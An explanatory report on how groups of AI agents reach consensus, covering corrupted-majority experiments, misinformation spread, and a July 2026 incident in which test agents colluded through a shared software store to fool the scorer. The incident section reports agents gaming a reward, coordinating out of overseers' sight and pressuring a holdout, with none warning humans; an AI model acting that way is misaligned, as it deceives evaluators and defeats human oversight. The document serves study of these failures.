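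The results are more similar than the words "capture" and "fragment" suggest. Two committed agents in a group of 12 raised the others' probability of dismissing by about eight points, which is within the 15 points that Dhayalkar found. In neither case did a small minority win the group over. The descriptions differ because the studies measure different things. Magistrali and Shani report the average choice between two options, which cannot deadlock. Berdoz and colleagues required every honest agent to hold exactly the same number, so one holdout could make a run fail.

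Another difference is that Magistrali and Shani's agents gained points for matching a partner, whereas Dhayalkar's rules come from models that were only given another view. Those models moved away from that view in 5 to 24 per cent of the exchanges where the two views were far apart.

The choice of model also had a large effect. In Dhayalkar's tests with 12 live agents, changing the model shifted the group's final confidence in false claims by up to 82 points, while changing who could talk to whom shifted it by at most 11. Magistrali and Shani's forecasts cover only one model, because the others they tried responded too uniformly to the alerts to be useful. All the models in these experiments are much smaller than the leading models of 2026, so any critical share measured on them may not apply to those larger models.

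### When most of the group is wrong

Groups of agents can come to believe falsehoods without anyone misleading them. In Dhayalkar's simulations, groups built on four of the eight models grew confident in popular falsehoods, such as the claim that goldfish have a three-second memory, as small shifts in each exchange accumulated over many rounds. The live groups behaved similarly, and those built on Qwen2.5-7B ended with an average confidence of 73 per cent in false claims.

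*The Consensus Trap* (2026) examines groups in which most members favour the same wrong answer. One of its examples is a travel assistant that consults five AI services. Three have private instructions to recommend a sponsored hotel, and the other two notice that the hotel is too small for the party. If the assistant decides by majority vote, the objection has no effect.

A better way of counting would not solve this. Suppose three agents answer A and two answer B. The group has two corrupted members if A is correct and three if B is correct, and a good rule should choose the correct answer either way. But the votes are the same in both cases, so a rule that uses only the answers, and treats all agents and answers alike, cannot choose A more than half the time when A is correct and B at least half the time when B is correct.

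The proposed remedy is for agents to share their reasoning before any of them has settled on an answer. Five agents take turns writing a single response, each adding at most 100 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time. The group writes five such responses and then votes on them.

The tests covered five models and six sets of reasoning problems, and corrupted some of the agents by privately telling them that a particular wrong answer was correct. With three of five Llama 3.3 70B agents corrupted, an ordinary vote was right 0.8 per cent of the time on a task of tracking seven objects. Turn-taking raised this to 89.1 per cent. When three or four of the five agents were corrupted, turn-taking improved accuracy by an average of 25.1 percentage points across all models and tasks. With one or two corrupted, the two methods were about equally accurate on average.

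The corrections outweighed the errors because the corrupted agents largely continued the correct reasoning in the shared response. In a smaller experiment with three corrupted agents, an honest turn raised the log-odds of the correct answer against the planted one by 0.352 on average, while a corrupted turn lowered them by 0.047. A full cycle of two honest turns and three corrupted ones raised them by 2 × 0.352 − 3 × 0.047, or about 0.56. The corrupted agents had received only a misleading hint. Agents that actively tried to mislead the others could do more damage per turn, which would reduce or reverse the gain.

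Shared reasoning can also spread a minority's mistake. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) had groups of three honest agents answer questions after one, two or all three had read a false passage. When one agent had read it, debate was never significantly more accurate than a vote among three independent answers. On moral questions, debate was 7 to 12 percentage points less accurate for all three models tested. When two or three agents had read the passage, debate was up to 24 points more accurate than voting, although one of the three models gained on only some of the tasks.

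Other agents were no more likely to adopt the misinformed agent's answer than that of any other dissenter, but it disagreed with them more often and so had more chances to change their minds. A one-sentence warning that the passage might be unreliable recovered up to 18 points of accuracy under voting. Independent votes thus protect a group against a mistaken minority, and shared reasoning helps more against a mistaken majority, but the agents usually cannot tell whether the minority or the majority is mistaken.

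### Groups with fixed membership

In all of these experiments the researchers chose the members of each group. The number of bad agents stayed the same throughout each attack, however well they did, whereas a successful meiotic driver becomes more common. To test Leigh's idea, an operator would have to copy agents according to some measure of success, so that both a cheat and a defence against it could spread.

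The honest agents also could not remove a cheat. In the recovery tests, Magistrali and Shani themselves removed the committed agents. Anand and Pappas's filter discarded proposals but did not remove the agents that made them.

### The Hugging Face incident

In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a large group of agents cooperated in misconduct outside any experiment on group behaviour. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in a cybersecurity test and intended them to work in isolation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined what happened for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Some of the agents had received accidentally impossible tasks. While looking for ways to cheat, these agents found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store.

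The roughly 1,200 agents on this message board sent more than 70,000 messages and files. In their main joint projects, they tried to fool the program that scored the test. About 700 of them took part in the attack, apparently to learn how the scoring worked.

Those 700 were 58 per cent of the agents on the board, but the other 500 were not an organised opposition. Wijk and colleagues found that the vast majority of the agents using the board on the afternoon of 11 July were taking part in the attack. Many of the others had probably finished earlier or arrived later. The attackers were at most a few per cent of all the agents that OpenAI launched, and most of the rest probably never found the board.

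Few agents objected. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an explainer website, counts at least 20 transcripts in which an agent asked itself whether to join the attack or other cheating, and three in which an agent considered warning a human. METR's investigators found no evidence that any agent gave a warning. One agent called the attack malicious in its reasoning and stayed out of it. Another wrote "We should obey collective" and stalled, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). Other agents then apparently persuaded it to run an experiment that would make it fail its own task.

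Other agents also took part in experiments that risked their own results to gain information for the group. Policing a group takes the same willingness to accept a loss, but here the shared benefit was a way to cheat. Every agent with an impossible task stood to gain from fooling the scorer, so in Leigh's terms the agents on the board were closer to a cabal than to a commonwealth. They developed signals such as VETO and STOP to coordinate their projects. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it.

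The investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 long transcripts, far too much to read by hand, so they relied heavily on AI agents for the analysis. These included GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. They did not notice it lying, but they were not confident they would have caught it if it had. Their data also lacked a small fraction of the agents' communication, so they may have missed some objections, though one that swayed many agents would probably have left traces among the 70,000 messages.
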